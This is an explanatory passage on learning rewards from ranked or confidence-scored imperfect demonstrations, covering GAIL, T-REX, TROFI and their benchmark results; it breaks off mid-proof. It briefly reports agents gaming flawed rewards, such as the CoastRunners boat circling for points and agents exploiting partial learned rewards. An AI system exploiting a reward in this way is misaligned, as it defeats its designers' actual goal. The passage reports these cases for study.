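# Learning from Ranked Trajectories and Confidence Scores When Demonstrations Are Imperfect

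## Why imperfect demonstrations need extra information

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task from recorded attempts at it, called demonstrations. The main alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Someone has to specify that reward first, which is harder than it sounds. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) mentions the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where an agent never finished the course because a bug let it get a high score by crashing round in circles.

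Most imitation learning methods assume that the demonstrator is an expert, but few demonstrators are. *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an agent that learns basketball from videos of the National Basketball Association. Even in that league, official statistics show 14.3 turnovers per game, and players also make mistakes that nobody records.

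Two families of methods supplement imperfect demonstrations with information from people. For ranking methods, people order the attempts from worst to best. For confidence methods, they estimate how likely it is that a given action came from an expert. Explaining why the recordings are not enough by themselves requires a little formal notation.

### States, policies and returns

Take a simulated two-legged robot that has to learn to walk. Researchers describe such a task as a Markov decision process, which has five parts:

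- a set of states $s$, here the robot's joint angles and velocities
- a set of actions $a$, here the torques at its joints
- a transition rule $P(s'|s,a)$, the probability of each next state given the current state and action
- a reward function $R(s,a)$, for instance the forward speed at that moment
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

"Markov" means that the next state depends on the present state and action alone, and not on how the robot got there.

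A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Running it produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in one attempt. The trajectory's return is the discounted sum of its rewards, $\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)$. In imitation learning, the agent is not given the reward function $R$. The experimenters usually know it and evaluate the trained policy by its ground-truth return, which for the walker is roughly how far it gets before it falls.

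One more quantity does much of the work in what follows. The occupancy measure of a policy records how often the policy visits each state-action pair:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a)=\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\Pr\nolimits_\pi(\text{the robot is in } s \text{ and takes } a \text{ at step } t),$$

where $\Pr_\pi$ is the probability when the robot follows $\pi$.

Multiplying $\rho_\pi$ by $1-\gamma$ gives a probability distribution $p_\pi(s,a)$. For example, with $\gamma=0.99$ the weights $\gamma^t$ add up to 100, so the factor is 0.01. If a walker stumbles a lot, much of the probability in $p_\pi$ is on stumbling states.

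*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) builds on two properties of the occupancy measure. Each valid occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, so matching the measure means matching the behaviour. The expected return is a sum of rewards weighted by the measure, $\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)R(s,a)$, so two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same return under every possible reward, including the one the experimenters keep hidden. A method that copies a demonstrator's occupancy measure therefore also copies the demonstrator's return.

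### How the standard methods copy faults

Behavioural cloning, the simplest method, fits a policy by supervised learning, using each recorded state as the input and the demonstrator's action as the correct output. With plenty of data, the best-fitting policy takes each action about as often as the demonstrators took it in that state. If a third of them lean too far forward in a certain stance, the clone does so about a third of the time. Cloning also adds errors of its own. A small error takes the robot into a state that no demonstration covers, where the next prediction is worse, and the errors compound. Even with expert data, Ho and Ermon could not get a cloned policy above 60% of expert performance on a simulated humanoid.

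Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks more promising for imperfect data, because it goes after the purpose of the behaviour. It infers a reward function that accounts for the demonstrations, and ordinary reinforcement learning then trains a policy on that reward. A reward for moving forward could in principle account for a clumsy walker, and an agent that optimised it would walk better than the walker did. The trouble is in what "accounts for" means. The version that Ho and Ermon analyse looks for a cost function $c$ (a reward with the sign reversed) by solving

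$$\max_{c}\Big(\min_{\pi}\,-H(\pi)+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c(s,a)]\Big)-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[c(s,a)],$$

where $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator's policy and $H$ is an entropy term that favours varied behaviour. The inner minimum is the best that any policy can do under $c$. The outer maximum picks the cost that leaves the demonstrator looking as good as possible by comparison. If a rival policy visits some state-action pair more often than the demonstrator does, a higher price on that pair widens the gap, and the search goes on until no such mismatch is left. Ho and Ermon prove the consequence: when $c$ may be any function at all and nothing else constrains it, reinforcement learning on the inferred cost yields exactly the demonstrator's occupancy measure. The agent stumbles as often as the demonstrator, and in the same places.

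Practical versions restrict the cost function, so they match the demonstrations less closely. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo et al., 2019) points out that they still depend on the quality of the demonstrations, because they search for a reward that makes the demonstrations look near-optimal. Some versions model the demonstrator as noisily rational, meaning that better trajectories are more probable but not certain. This accounts for occasional mistakes, but repeated mistakes look like preferences under this model.

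Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), Ho and Ermon's own method, skips the inferred reward and matches occupancy measures directly. It trains two networks against each other. One is the agent's policy, with parameters $\theta$. The other is a discriminator $D_w$, a classifier that receives a state-action pair $x=(s,a)$ and outputs a number near 1 if the pair looks like the agent's and near 0 if it looks like a demonstrated one. Leaving out an optional entropy term, the objective is

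$$\min_{\theta}\max_{w}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}[\log D_w(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{demo}}}[\log(1-D_w(x))],$$

with $p_\theta$ and $p_{\text{demo}}$ the normalised occupancy measures of the agent and of the demonstrations. Training alternates between the two networks. The discriminator takes a step towards better classification, then the policy takes a reinforcement-learning step with $-\log D_w(x)$ as its reward, and the agent collects fresh trajectories for the next round.

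It is worth working out what that reward amounts to. For a fixed policy the best possible discriminator is $D(x)=p_\theta(x)/(p_\theta(x)+p_{\text{demo}}(x))$, so

$$-\log D(x)=\log\!\left(1+\frac{p_{\text{demo}}(x)}{p_\theta(x)}\right).$$

The reward for a state-action pair depends only on how common the pair is in the demonstrations relative to the agent's own behaviour. Suppose the demonstrators stumble twice as often as the agent currently does. The agent then receives a reward of $\log 3\approx1.10$ for stumbling, against $\log 2\approx0.69$ for any action it already performs at the demonstrators' rate, so training encourages it to stumble more. At the optimum, the two distributions are identical, the discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere, and the agent repeats the demonstrators' faults as often as they do.

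Suppose a share $\alpha$ of the data comes from an optimal policy and the rest from weaker ones. Because expected return is a weighted sum over the occupancy measure, an agent that matches the mixture exactly earns $\alpha$ times the optimal return plus $1-\alpha$ times the average return of the weaker policies. If good walkers cover 8 metres, poor ones cover 2, and each group supplies half the data, the agent can expect to cover about 5 metres.

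Real training does worse than this. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) built mixed data sets for four simulated bodies by combining demonstrations from a fully trained policy with demonstrations from an early, half-trained version of it. On the two-legged Walker2d, with half the data optimal, the demonstrations had an average return of 3,097. GAIL reached 3,703 when trained on only the optimal half, but 949 when trained on all the data, where behavioural cloning reached 308. With a tenth of the data optimal, the demonstrations averaged 1,063, and training on all of them gave returns of 738 for GAIL and 437 for cloning. On all four bodies and in both mixes, GAIL and cloning ended below the average of the data they learned from. The poor demonstrations came from a half-trained network, and those from clumsy humans may harm learning more or less, but the gap between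 949 and 3,703 is large enough to make sorting the data worth some trouble.

### Why the data cannot sort themselves

The obvious remedy is to train on the good part. Somebody then has to know which part that is.

Suppose we have a hundred recordings of the walker. In fifty it walks upright, and in the other fifty it pitches forward and rolls. A person watching can tell which recordings are failures because they know the goal is to walk. The learner has only the states and actions, which are equally probable whether the demonstrators wanted to walk and failed half the time, were practising a stunt fall and stayed upright half the time, or meant to do both. In the notation above, the pooled data follow $\alpha\,p_{\text{opt}}+(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{non}}$, where the two distributions belong to the optimal and the non-optimal demonstrators. Swapping the two distributions and replacing $\alpha$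 with $1-\alpha$ gives the same sum. More recordings do not help, because they only make the estimate of that sum more precise.

Armstrong and Mindermann make this point much more generally. They describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", a rule that turns a reward into a policy and so contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. Even if an observer knows the policy perfectly, for any reward function there is some planner that turns that reward into that policy. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that outputs the policy regardless of the reward.

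Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations would not rule out such planners, even though they seem contrived. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes an explanation, and the contrived explanations are among the simplest by that measure. Any sensible account of a person also has a counterpart of about the same complexity, with the opposite reward and a planner that reliably acts against it. For example, someone who walks well could be described as wanting to fall over and consistently failing to. This part of the argument is only semi-formal, since program length depends on the choice of programming language. They conclude that the observer has to add some assumption about what people want or how they err, which cannot be learned from behaviour alone.

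How much should this worry a practitioner? Less than the theorem might suggest, I think one can fairly say, though not zero.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that current IRL methods do well on many well-specified problems, where the designers have in effect supplied the assumption. Pan and colleagues' method separates good from bad state-action pairs by using the identity of the demonstrator behind each one, on the assumption that demonstrators differ in skill. Because the method can still put the good pairs in the bad class, they have an expert check five pairs, though checking only one worked about as well. With enough structure in place, the missing information can therefore shrink to one yes-or-no answer, which a person must still provide.

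Another way to break the tie is to assume that most of the demonstrations are good. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) reports that several data-filtering methods do this, but warns that the assumption may fail when the data come from non-experts, whose demonstrations are the ones that need filtering.

### What people can add

Before rankings and confidence scores came into use with deep networks, researchers had tried other kinds of label. In *Distance Minimization for Reward Learning from Scored Trajectories*, Burchfiel, Tomasi and Parr (2016) had the expert score whole trajectories instead of demonstrating the task. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known state features and found the weights by linear regression on the scores. In a navigation task on a satellite image, with a simulated judge limited to five score levels, the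 policies achieved over 0.8 of the optimal value on average. El Asri, Piot and colleagues also learned from scores on whole trajectories in *Score-based inverse reinforcement learning* (2016), and noted that an expert could score existing logs. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* (2016), Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson used attempts labeled as successes or failures, reasoning that failures are plentiful when people learn by trial and error.

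Ranking attempts is easier for a judge than scoring them numerically, because the judge only has to decide which went better, rather than approximate a sum of hidden rewards. A ranking is still enough to rule out some of the bad explanations above. Brown and colleagues observe that a reward of zero everywhere makes any set of demonstrations look optimal, and that a single pair of unequally ranked attempts rules it out. The ranking also rules out the mirror-image reward, which would put the attempts in reverse order. Brown and colleagues' T-REX is the best-known method that learns from rankings.

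A confidence score gives the probability that a single state-action pair came from the expert and not from a weaker demonstrator, so it shows directly which part of the mixture is good. Wu and colleagues introduced two methods that use these scores, 2IWIL and IC-GAIL. *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2021) divides earlier work into methods based on rankings and methods based on confidence, and *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026), on robot imitation, still makes much the same division.

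Rankings and confidence scores serve different aims. Suppose three people steer the walker, and it covers 2, 5 and 8 metres. Confidence scores let the learner give more weight to the 8-metre demonstration and less to the others. The learner tries to match that demonstrator's occupancy measure, so if everything works, the agent walks about 8 metres. Weighting cannot add behaviour that nobody recorded, so if the best demonstrator had managed only 5 metres, the target would be 5 metres.

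With a ranking, the learner looks for a reward function that scores the 8-metre attempt above the 5-metre one, and the 5-metre one above the 2-metre one. If the function it finds rewards forward speed, reinforcement learning can then reach 12 or 20 metres, farther than any demonstrator went. But the ranking contains no information about attempts beyond 8 metres, and other functions fit the same order. The best attempt may also have had the longest stride or lasted longest before the fall. The learner has to work out from the recordings which of these differences made it better.

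## How T-REX learns a reward from ranked trajectories

T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation), by Brown and colleagues, has two steps. First, a neural network is trained to assign higher total reward to higher-ranked trajectories. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy to maximize that learned reward.

T-REX takes a set of trajectories $\tau_1,\ldots,\tau_m$ ranked from worst to best. It uses only their order, so the judge can rank them in any way, such as by comparing two at a time or rating each on a scale.

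### The loss function

The network takes one state $s$ and outputs a predicted reward $\hat r_\theta(s)$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. Adding these up over a trajectory gives a predicted return,

$$\hat J_\theta(\tau)=\sum_{s\in\tau}\hat r_\theta(s).$$

Take two trajectories and write $\tau_i\prec\tau_j$ when the judge ranked $\tau_j$ higher. T-REX converts the two predicted returns into a probability with a softmax, which exponentiates both numbers and divides by their sum:

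$$P(\tau_i\prec\tau_j)=\frac{\exp\hat J_\theta(\tau_j)}{\exp\hat J_\theta(\tau_i)+\exp\hat J_\theta(\tau_j)}.$$

This is the probability that the network gives to the judge's actual verdict. The loss is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of that probability, summed over the ranked pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{\tau_i\prec\tau_j}\log\frac{\exp\hat J_\theta(\tau_j)}{\exp\hat J_\theta(\tau_i)+\exp\hat J_\theta(\tau_j)}.$$

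Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 1 for the worse attempt and 2 for the better one. The predicted probability of the correct ranking is $e^2/(e^1+e^2)=0.731$, and the loss is $-\log 0.731=0.313$. If the sums are swapped, the probability falls to 0.269 and the loss rises to 1.313. A network that cannot distinguish the attempts gives them equal sums, so the probability is 0.5 and the loss is $\log 2\approx0.693$.

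Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. The derivative of the loss with respect to the predicted reward is $-(1-P)$ for each state in the better attempt and $+(1-P)$ for each state in the worse one. Each update therefore pushes the predicted rewards up for states in the better attempt and down for states in the worse one, with the same strength for every state. In the example above, that strength is 0.269 when the network ranks the attempts correctly and 0.731 when it ranks them incorrectly. If a state appears equally often in both attempts, the pushes cancel.

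Over many pairs, training raises the predicted reward for whatever is more common in high-ranked attempts than in low-ranked ones. For the two-legged walker, predicted reward would rise for upright stances and fall for sprawling ones, although nobody labeled individual moments as good or bad. It would also rise for longer strides if the faster walkers happened to take them.

### Where the formula comes from

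The softmax over two strengths is much older than deep learning. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to a 1928 paper on chess by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952, and it has their names. In the Bradley-Terry model each player $i$ has a positive strength $\pi_i$ and beats player $j$ with probability

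$$p_{ij}=\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j}.$$

T-REX treats each trajectory as a player whose strength is $\exp\hat J_\theta(\tau)$. Christiano, Leike and colleagues had already trained rewards with this loss in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They compare it to the Elo ratings used in chess, where the difference between two players' points estimates the probability that one beats the other. Developers train reward models for language models with the same pairwise loss, which *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes as part of the standard recipe.

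Hamilton and colleagues credit Good (1955) with one argument for the Bradley-Terry formula, which is that it makes odds multiply. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 1, and B beats C at 2 to 1, then A should beat C at 6 to 1. Requiring this of every trio of players leads to the Bradley-Terry formula. The main alternative, the Thurstone-Mosteller model, uses the normal distribution instead of the logistic, and Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually fit data about equally well.

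T-REX's stronger assumption is that an attempt's strength is the sum of its states' rewards, with every state weighted equally regardless of when it occurs. Christiano and colleagues observe that such a sum models a judge who does not care when things happen within a clip. The model would be a poor fit for a judge who mostly remembers how an attempt ended.

The Plackett-Luce model represents a whole ranked list at once instead of splitting it into pairs. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) compares it with Bradley-Terry on a simulated robot arm, using preferences from a vision-language model. Both models are used to learn a reward function that explains the observed order.

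### What the loss leaves undetermined

Because the probability depends only on the difference between the two sums, some properties of the reward have no effect on the loss. Let both attempts have $L$ states, and add a constant $c$ to the reward of every state. Both sums grow by $cL$, and the extra factor cancels:

$$\frac{e^{\hat J(\tau_j)+cL}}{e^{\hat J(\tau_i)+cL}+e^{\hat J(\tau_j)+cL}}=\frac{e^{cL}\,e^{\hat J(\tau_j)}}{e^{cL}\big(e^{\hat J(\tau_i)}+e^{\hat J(\tau_j)}\big)}=\frac{e^{\hat J(\tau_j)}}{e^{\hat J(\tau_i)}+e^{\hat J(\tau_j)}}.$$

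With $L=50$ and $c=0.1$, sums of 1 and 2 become 6 and 7, and the probability is still 0.731. *OR Else* (2026) likewise observes that the data do not fix where zero lies on the scale of a language-model reward.

If the lengths differ, the constant no longer cancels. Adding 0.1 per state to attempts of 40 and 50 steps raises their sums by 4 and 5, which shifts the difference by 1 in favour of the longer attempt. A network trained only on whole recordings of unequal length could therefore fit many rankings by giving every state the same positive reward, which ranks attempts by length alone.

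Adding a constant to every step's reward can change what a policy learns, at least in tasks that can end early. If each step earns a small positive reward, the agent gains by staying alive, but if each step earns a small negative one, it gains by ending the episode at once, for example by falling over. Christiano and colleagues normalised their predicted rewards to an average of zero. They also removed early endings from their tasks, because ending an episode when the robot falls gives the learner information about the goal even if it never sees the reward.

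The rankings don't fix the scale of the rewards either. If the network already orders every pair correctly, multiplying all its rewards by ten lowers the loss further, from 0.313 to about 0.00005 in the example. Hamilton and colleagues give the classical condition for finite strengths in the Bradley-Terry model: for every division of the players into two groups, someone in each group must have beaten someone in the other. A strict ranking violates this condition because the worst attempt never beats another. In practice, the scale stays limited because training stops after a set number of steps and T-REX introduces noise into its own labels.

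### Cutting trajectories into segments

That noise comes from a shortage of data. A dozen ranked trajectories give only $12\times11/2=66$ pairs, which is very few for training a neural network. Brown and colleagues therefore train on segments, short stretches cut at random from the trajectories. Each segment is given the rank of its trajectory. A trajectory of 1,000 steps contains 951 different segments of 50 steps, so one pair of trajectories yields about 900,000 pairs of segments. Most of these overlap heavily, but they still provide far more varied training data than 66 pairs of whole trajectories.

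The random cuts make some labels wrong. A walker that covers 8 metres may spend its last 50 steps on the floor, while one that covers only 2 metres may walk well for the first second. If the cuts pick those two stretches, the label ranks lying on the floor above walking. Brown and colleagues accept this as weak supervision, and the softmax tolerates some wrong labels. Suppose that for some kind of pair one label in five is wrong. The loss is then lowest when the network predicts a probability of 0.8, which corresponds to a gap of $\log 4\approx1.39$ between the two summed rewards. A larger gap would increase the loss on the wrong labels by more than it reduced the loss on the right ones.

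For Atari games, Brown and colleagues restrict where segments start. They cut a segment from the worse game first, then cut one of equal length from the better game, starting at the same time step or later. This worked better than cutting at random, and they suggest two likely reasons. The rule avoids comparing the late part of a poor game with the opening of a good one, where the poor game may well be further along. It also encourages rewards that rise as the game progresses. The drawback, presumably, is that the network can get part of its accuracy by recognising how late in the game a screen comes from.

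In the racing game Enduro, learning from short segments produced an agent that could not score any points. For that game, Brown and colleagues instead used 2,000 pairs of whole games, keeping only one frame in every three to six.

### Other practical choices

Brown and colleagues ran their robot experiments in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. To prevent overfitting, they trained five reward networks, each on its own random pairs, and averaged their outputs to get the agent's reward. Before averaging, they divided each network's output by its standard deviation so that a network with large outputs would not dominate. This division fixes the scale of the reward but not its zero point.

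The robots also received a control penalty, a deduction for large joint torques. Brown and colleagues took it from OpenAI Gym, the standard collection of tasks they were using, and describe it as a common safety prior for robots. An agent trained on the penalty alone did not learn to move forward, so it needed the learned reward for that. But the penalty is part of the tasks' own reward functions, so the agent was given a small part of the true reward directly. Christiano and colleagues had instead removed the torque penalties, because a person watching a video cannot see torques.

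On Atari, the network takes stacks of four consecutive frames as input. Brown and colleagues blanked out the score and the number of lives, because the network could otherwise have learned to rely on the displayed score, perhaps on its number of digits, instead of the gameplay. They also covered other indicators that could reveal progress, such as the number of enemy ships left in Beam Rider and the oxygen meter in Seaquest.

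On Atari, T-REX passes each learned reward through a sigmoid, which maps it to between 0 and 1, before giving it to the agent. This keeps rewards at a manageable size, but it also makes every reward positive, so surviving longer always increases the total. The sigmoid can also change which of two trajectories has the higher total. Two states with raw rewards of 6 and 0 sum to 6, while two states with rewards of 2 each sum to 4, but after the sigmoid the totals are 1.50 and 1.76. The agent therefore maximises a somewhat different quantity from the one trained on the rankings.

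T-REX needs no record of the demonstrator's actions, because its reward depends only on states. In principle, it could learn from ranked videos of people doing a task, even if nobody logged their joint torques or button presses. Learning the reward does not require a simulator either, because it is an ordinary classification problem on stored data. Brown and colleagues used the simulator afterwards, to train the agent on the learned reward with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

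### Results on simulated robots

Brown and colleagues (2019) tested T-REX on three simulated bodies that must move forward as fast as possible without falling: HalfCheetah, a flat two-legged runner; Hopper, a single leg; and Ant, which has four legs. To get demonstrations, they briefly trained a PPO agent on the true reward, saved its policy every five training steps, and recorded one trajectory from each saved version. They kept only the worst trajectories. Stage 1 uses the very worst, and later stages add somewhat better ones.

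The baselines are GAIL and behavioral cloning from observation (BCO), which estimates the missing actions with its own model. Performance is the distance travelled, averaged over 25 trials. The last column shows PPO's performance when trained on the true reward.

| Task | Demonstrations | Best demonstration | T-REX | BCO | GAIL | PPO on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, stage 1 | 9 | 12.52 | 46.90 | 7.71 | 7.39 | 199.11 |
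| HalfCheetah, stage 2 | 12 | 44.98 | 61.56 | 23.59 | 8.42 | 199.11 |
| HalfCheetah, stage 3 | 24 | 89.87 | 143.40 | 57.13 | 26.28 | 199.11 |
| Hopper, stage 1 | 9 | 3.70 | 15.13 | 3.52 | 8.09 | 15.94 |
| Hopper, stage 2 | 12 | 5.40 | 10.10 | 4.41 | 10.99 | 15.94 |
| Hopper, stage 3 | 18 | 7.95 | 15.80 | 4.58 | 12.63 | 15.94 |
| Ant, stage 1 | 12 | 1.56 | 4.93 | 1.06 | 0.95 | 182.23 |
| Ant, stage 2 | 40 | 54.64 | 7.34 | 26.56 | 5.84 | 182.23 |

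T-REX went farther than the best demonstration in seven of the eight cases. On HalfCheetah stage 1 it covered nearly four times the distance, and on Hopper it came close to PPO trained on the true reward. How it moved still depended heavily on the demonstrations. In the stage 1 HalfCheetah demonstrations the agent crawls, and T-REX learned to crawl faster. It found a near-optimal gait only with the stage 3 demonstrations.

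Ant is the exception. With stage 2 demonstrations, the agent covered a distance of 7.34, compared with 54.64 for the best demonstration and 26.56 for BCO. With stage 1 demonstrations, it covered 4.93, far short of the 182.23 that the body can cover. Predicted returns followed true returns less closely on Ant than on the other two bodies.

GAIL's results on Hopper do not fit the simple account of imitation either, because GAIL beat the best demonstration in all three stages. One possible explanation is that the usual version of Hopper ends the episode when the robot falls, and GAIL's reward, $-\log D$, is positive for every state-action pair, so an agent collects more reward by staying upright longer. If that is right, the episode endings gave GAIL a little information about the task's goal.

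### Results on Atari games

For each of eight Atari games, Brown and colleagues recorded 12 full games from partly trained PPO agents. They trained the T-REX agent for 50 million frames and measured its score in the real game.

| Game | T-REX | Best demonstration | Average demonstration | GAIL | BCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 32,345.8 | 800 | 627 | 0 | 150 |
| Breakout | 221.3 | 32 | 14.5 | 0.28 | 13 |
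| Enduro | 586.8 | 84 | 39.8 | 0.28 | 8 |
| Beam Rider | 3,335.7 | 1,332 | 686.0 | 355.5 | 568 |
| Space Invaders | 1,032.5 | 600 | 332.9 | 370.2 | 88 |
| Seaquest | 747.3 | 600 | 373.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | −2.0 | −6 | −15.6 | −21 | −21 |
| Hero | 0 | 13,235 | 6,742.0 | 0 | 2,167 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration on seven of the eight games and scored more than twice as high on four. On Breakout it reached 221.3 points from demonstrations that never passed 32. On Hero it scored zero, while the best demonstration scored 13,235. Brown and colleagues attribute this to poor extrapolation and a more complex game. On Pong the agent improved on the demonstrations but still lost slightly more points than it won, because the learned reward favoured long games over winning.

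These figures make T-REX look better than it might in practice, because Brown and colleagues trained the agent three times per game and report the best of the three, averaged over 30 episodes. A user without access to the true score would not know which agent to keep. GAIL had the advantage of receiving the demonstrators' actions, and because it was very sensitive to poor demonstrations, Brown and colleagues also gave it ten episodes from the best demonstrating policy instead of the mixed set. It still beat the average demonstration only on Space Invaders.

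The demonstrations were also very weak, which leaves a lot of room for improvement. Brown and colleagues compare T-REX with DQfD+A, a 2018 method by Ibarz and colleagues that combines demonstrations with preference labels collected while the agent trains. DQfD+A's demonstrations were on average 38 times better. On the seven games with scores for both methods, T-REX did better on three (Breakout, Q\*bert and Seaquest) and DQfD+A did better on four, scoring 35,000 points on Hero. Ranking T-REX's 12 demonstrations takes at most 66 comparisons, while DQfD+A used 3,400 labels.

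Those extra labels do help. When Christiano and colleagues instead collected all comparisons at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to exploit a reward that captured only part of the task. T-REX always relies on a single ranking from the start, with no corrections afterwards.

### Demonstrations from novice players

The faults of PPO agents may be more regular than those of human beginners, so Brown and colleagues also used recordings of novices from the Atari Grand Challenge data set, with 12 games for each of five titles. T-REX reached 6,869.2 on Q\*bert against a best human score of 875, 1,092.0 on Space Invaders against 470, and 20,000.2 on Video Pinball against 4,210.

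It failed on the other two games. On Ms Pacman it scored 550.7, below the novices' average of 818.3, and on Montezuma's Revenge it scored 0, while the best novice scored 2,600. Both games involve navigating a maze and balancing several objectives, such as collecting objects while avoiding enemies. These failures with human demonstrations are consistent with its failure with artificial ones on Hero, a similar game.

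In these experiments, Brown and colleagues ranked the demonstrations by their ground-truth returns, not by human judgment, for both the novices' games and the agents'. T-REX never saw the returns, but the rankings it received were free of errors and based on the same quantity later used to evaluate it. The results therefore show how well the method learns a reward from a correct ranking. Brown and colleagues ran separate tests with noisy rankings by crowd workers and with rankings based on the order in which a learning agent had produced its demonstrations.

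A later experiment suggests that predicting the order of trajectories well is not enough to produce a good policy. *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?* (2022) trained T-REX on five robot manipulation tasks, with rankings computed from similarity scores. The predicted returns correlated well with true returns on four of the five tasks, but the resulting policies beat behavioural cloning on only two.

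### TROFI: the same reward without a simulator

In T-REX's second step, the agent practises, usually for millions of steps. This is easy in a simulator but often slow or expensive elsewhere. *TROFI* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2025) keeps the reward step but replaces the practice with offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy entirely from stored data. Several of the researchers work at the games company Electronic Arts, and they have game development in mind. Studios hold large logs from players of all skill levels, but often have no reward function for the behaviour they want from a computer-controlled character.

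TROFI works in three steps. It trains a T-REX reward network on a ranked subset of the stored trajectories, then uses the network to attach a reward to every transition in the whole data set, ranked or not. The last step trains a policy on the labelled data with TD3+BC, an existing offline algorithm that chooses the policy $\pi$ by

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\Big[\lambda\,Q(s,\pi(s))-\big(\pi(s)-a\big)^2\Big].$$

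Here $D$ is the data set, $Q(s,a)$ is a learned estimate of the discounted return after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\lambda$ balances the two terms. The first term favours actions with a high estimated return. The second is behavioural cloning, which pulls the policy towards the recorded actions. This is necessary because the estimates can be badly wrong for actions that aren't in the data, and an offline agent can't correct them by trying those actions. The cloning term also means that TROFI needs the demonstrators' actions, although its reward step alone does not.

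Sestini and colleagues tested TROFI on twelve data sets from D4RL, a standard offline benchmark. HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d have four data sets each, with behaviour ranging from mediocre to expert. Scores are normalised so that an expert gets about 100. The table shows the published scores averaged over the twelve data sets.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| TROFI | 84.8 |
| TD3+BC with the true reward | 82.7 |
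| ORIL | 67.2 |
| DWBC | 56.8 |
| Behavioural cloning | 48.6 |
| TD3+BC with the same reward everywhere | 36.3 |
| TD3+BC with random rewards | 25.0 |

ORIL and DWBC are offline imitation methods that need some expert demonstrations, which Sestini and colleagues supplied. TROFI used no expert demonstrations, though its ranking again came from the true reward of each episode rather than from people.

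The learned reward's surprising advantage over the true one comes partly from how the scores were chosen. Sestini and colleagues tried ranking 100, 50, 10 or 5% of the trajectories, and the headline score for each data set is the best of the four. When the same percentage is used for every data set, the average is between 80.0 and 82.3, slightly below the average for the true reward. That is still a strong result, and it hardly depends on how many trajectories are ranked. Ranking 5% gave an average of 80.3, and for one of the Hopper data sets 5% is only ten trajectories. Sestini and colleagues don't explain why ranking fewer trajectories sometimes works better than ranking all of them.

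On some data sets, the advantage over the true reward is too large for this choice alone to explain. On the mediocre Hopper data, TROFI scored at least 69.4 with every percentage, against 59.3 for the true reward. Sestini and colleagues think the learned reward can be easier to work with because the estimate $Q$ follows it more closely. On the mediocre HalfCheetah data, the correlation between $Q$ and the actual discounted rewards was 0.56 with TROFI's reward and 0.14 with the true one. Rescaling the true reward to resemble the learned one improved the policy, although rescaling should not change which policy is best. They examined only four data sets for this analysis and call their findings initial.

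They also built a test closer to their intended use, a 3D city where the agent has to take an elevator, cross a bridge between buildings and shoot through a wall to reach its goal. TROFI scored 34.5 and the true reward 34.4, but behavioural cloning scored 33.8 and a constant reward 33.1. Most of the performance seems to come from copying the data, so the test is weak evidence of the quality of TROFI's learned reward.

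TROFI did poorly on Adroit, a set of tasks for a simulated robot hand. Its scores over twelve data sets totalled 128.4, compared with 124.0 for training with the true reward and 706.6 for behavioural cloning. Since the true reward did no better, the weak point was probably the offline algorithm, TD3+BC, and not the ranking. Replacing TD3+BC with implicit Q-learning raised TROFI's total to 588.3, still below behavioural cloning.

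## When the learned reward beats the demonstrator and when it misleads

T-REX scored nearly seven times as much as its best demonstration on Breakout and zero on Hero. The rankings were correct in both games, so ranking errors don't explain the difference. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) proves a condition under which a learned reward is good enough to beat the demonstrator. It also introduces D-REX, which makes its own rankings by adding noise to a cloned policy.

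### A sufficient condition

The theorem assumes that the learned reward is a weighted sum of features of the state, $\hat R(s)=w^\top\phi(s)$. The features can be as complicated as the activations inside a neural network, but the absolute values of the weights may add up to at most 1. The true reward differs from the learned one by an error, $R^*(s)=\hat R(s)+\epsilon(s)$. Theorem 1 guarantees that the trained policy $\hat\pi$ earns a higher true return than the demonstrations if

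$$J(\pi^*)-J(\mathcal D)>\epsilon_\Phi+\frac{2\|\epsilon\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}.$$

- $J(\pi^*)$ is the true return of an optimal policy and $J(\mathcal D)$ the average true return of the demonstrations, so the left side is the demonstrators' shortfall.
- $\|\epsilon\|_\infty$ is the largest reward error in any state.
- $\epsilon_\Phi$ measures how differently the trained policy and the optimal policy behave. Each policy has an expected discounted total for each feature, and $\epsilon_\Phi$ is the largest gap between the two policies' totals.
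- $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

The proof compares shortfalls. If the trained policy falls short of the optimum by less than the demonstrators do, it beats them. Writing $\Phi$ for the list of feature totals, its shortfall is

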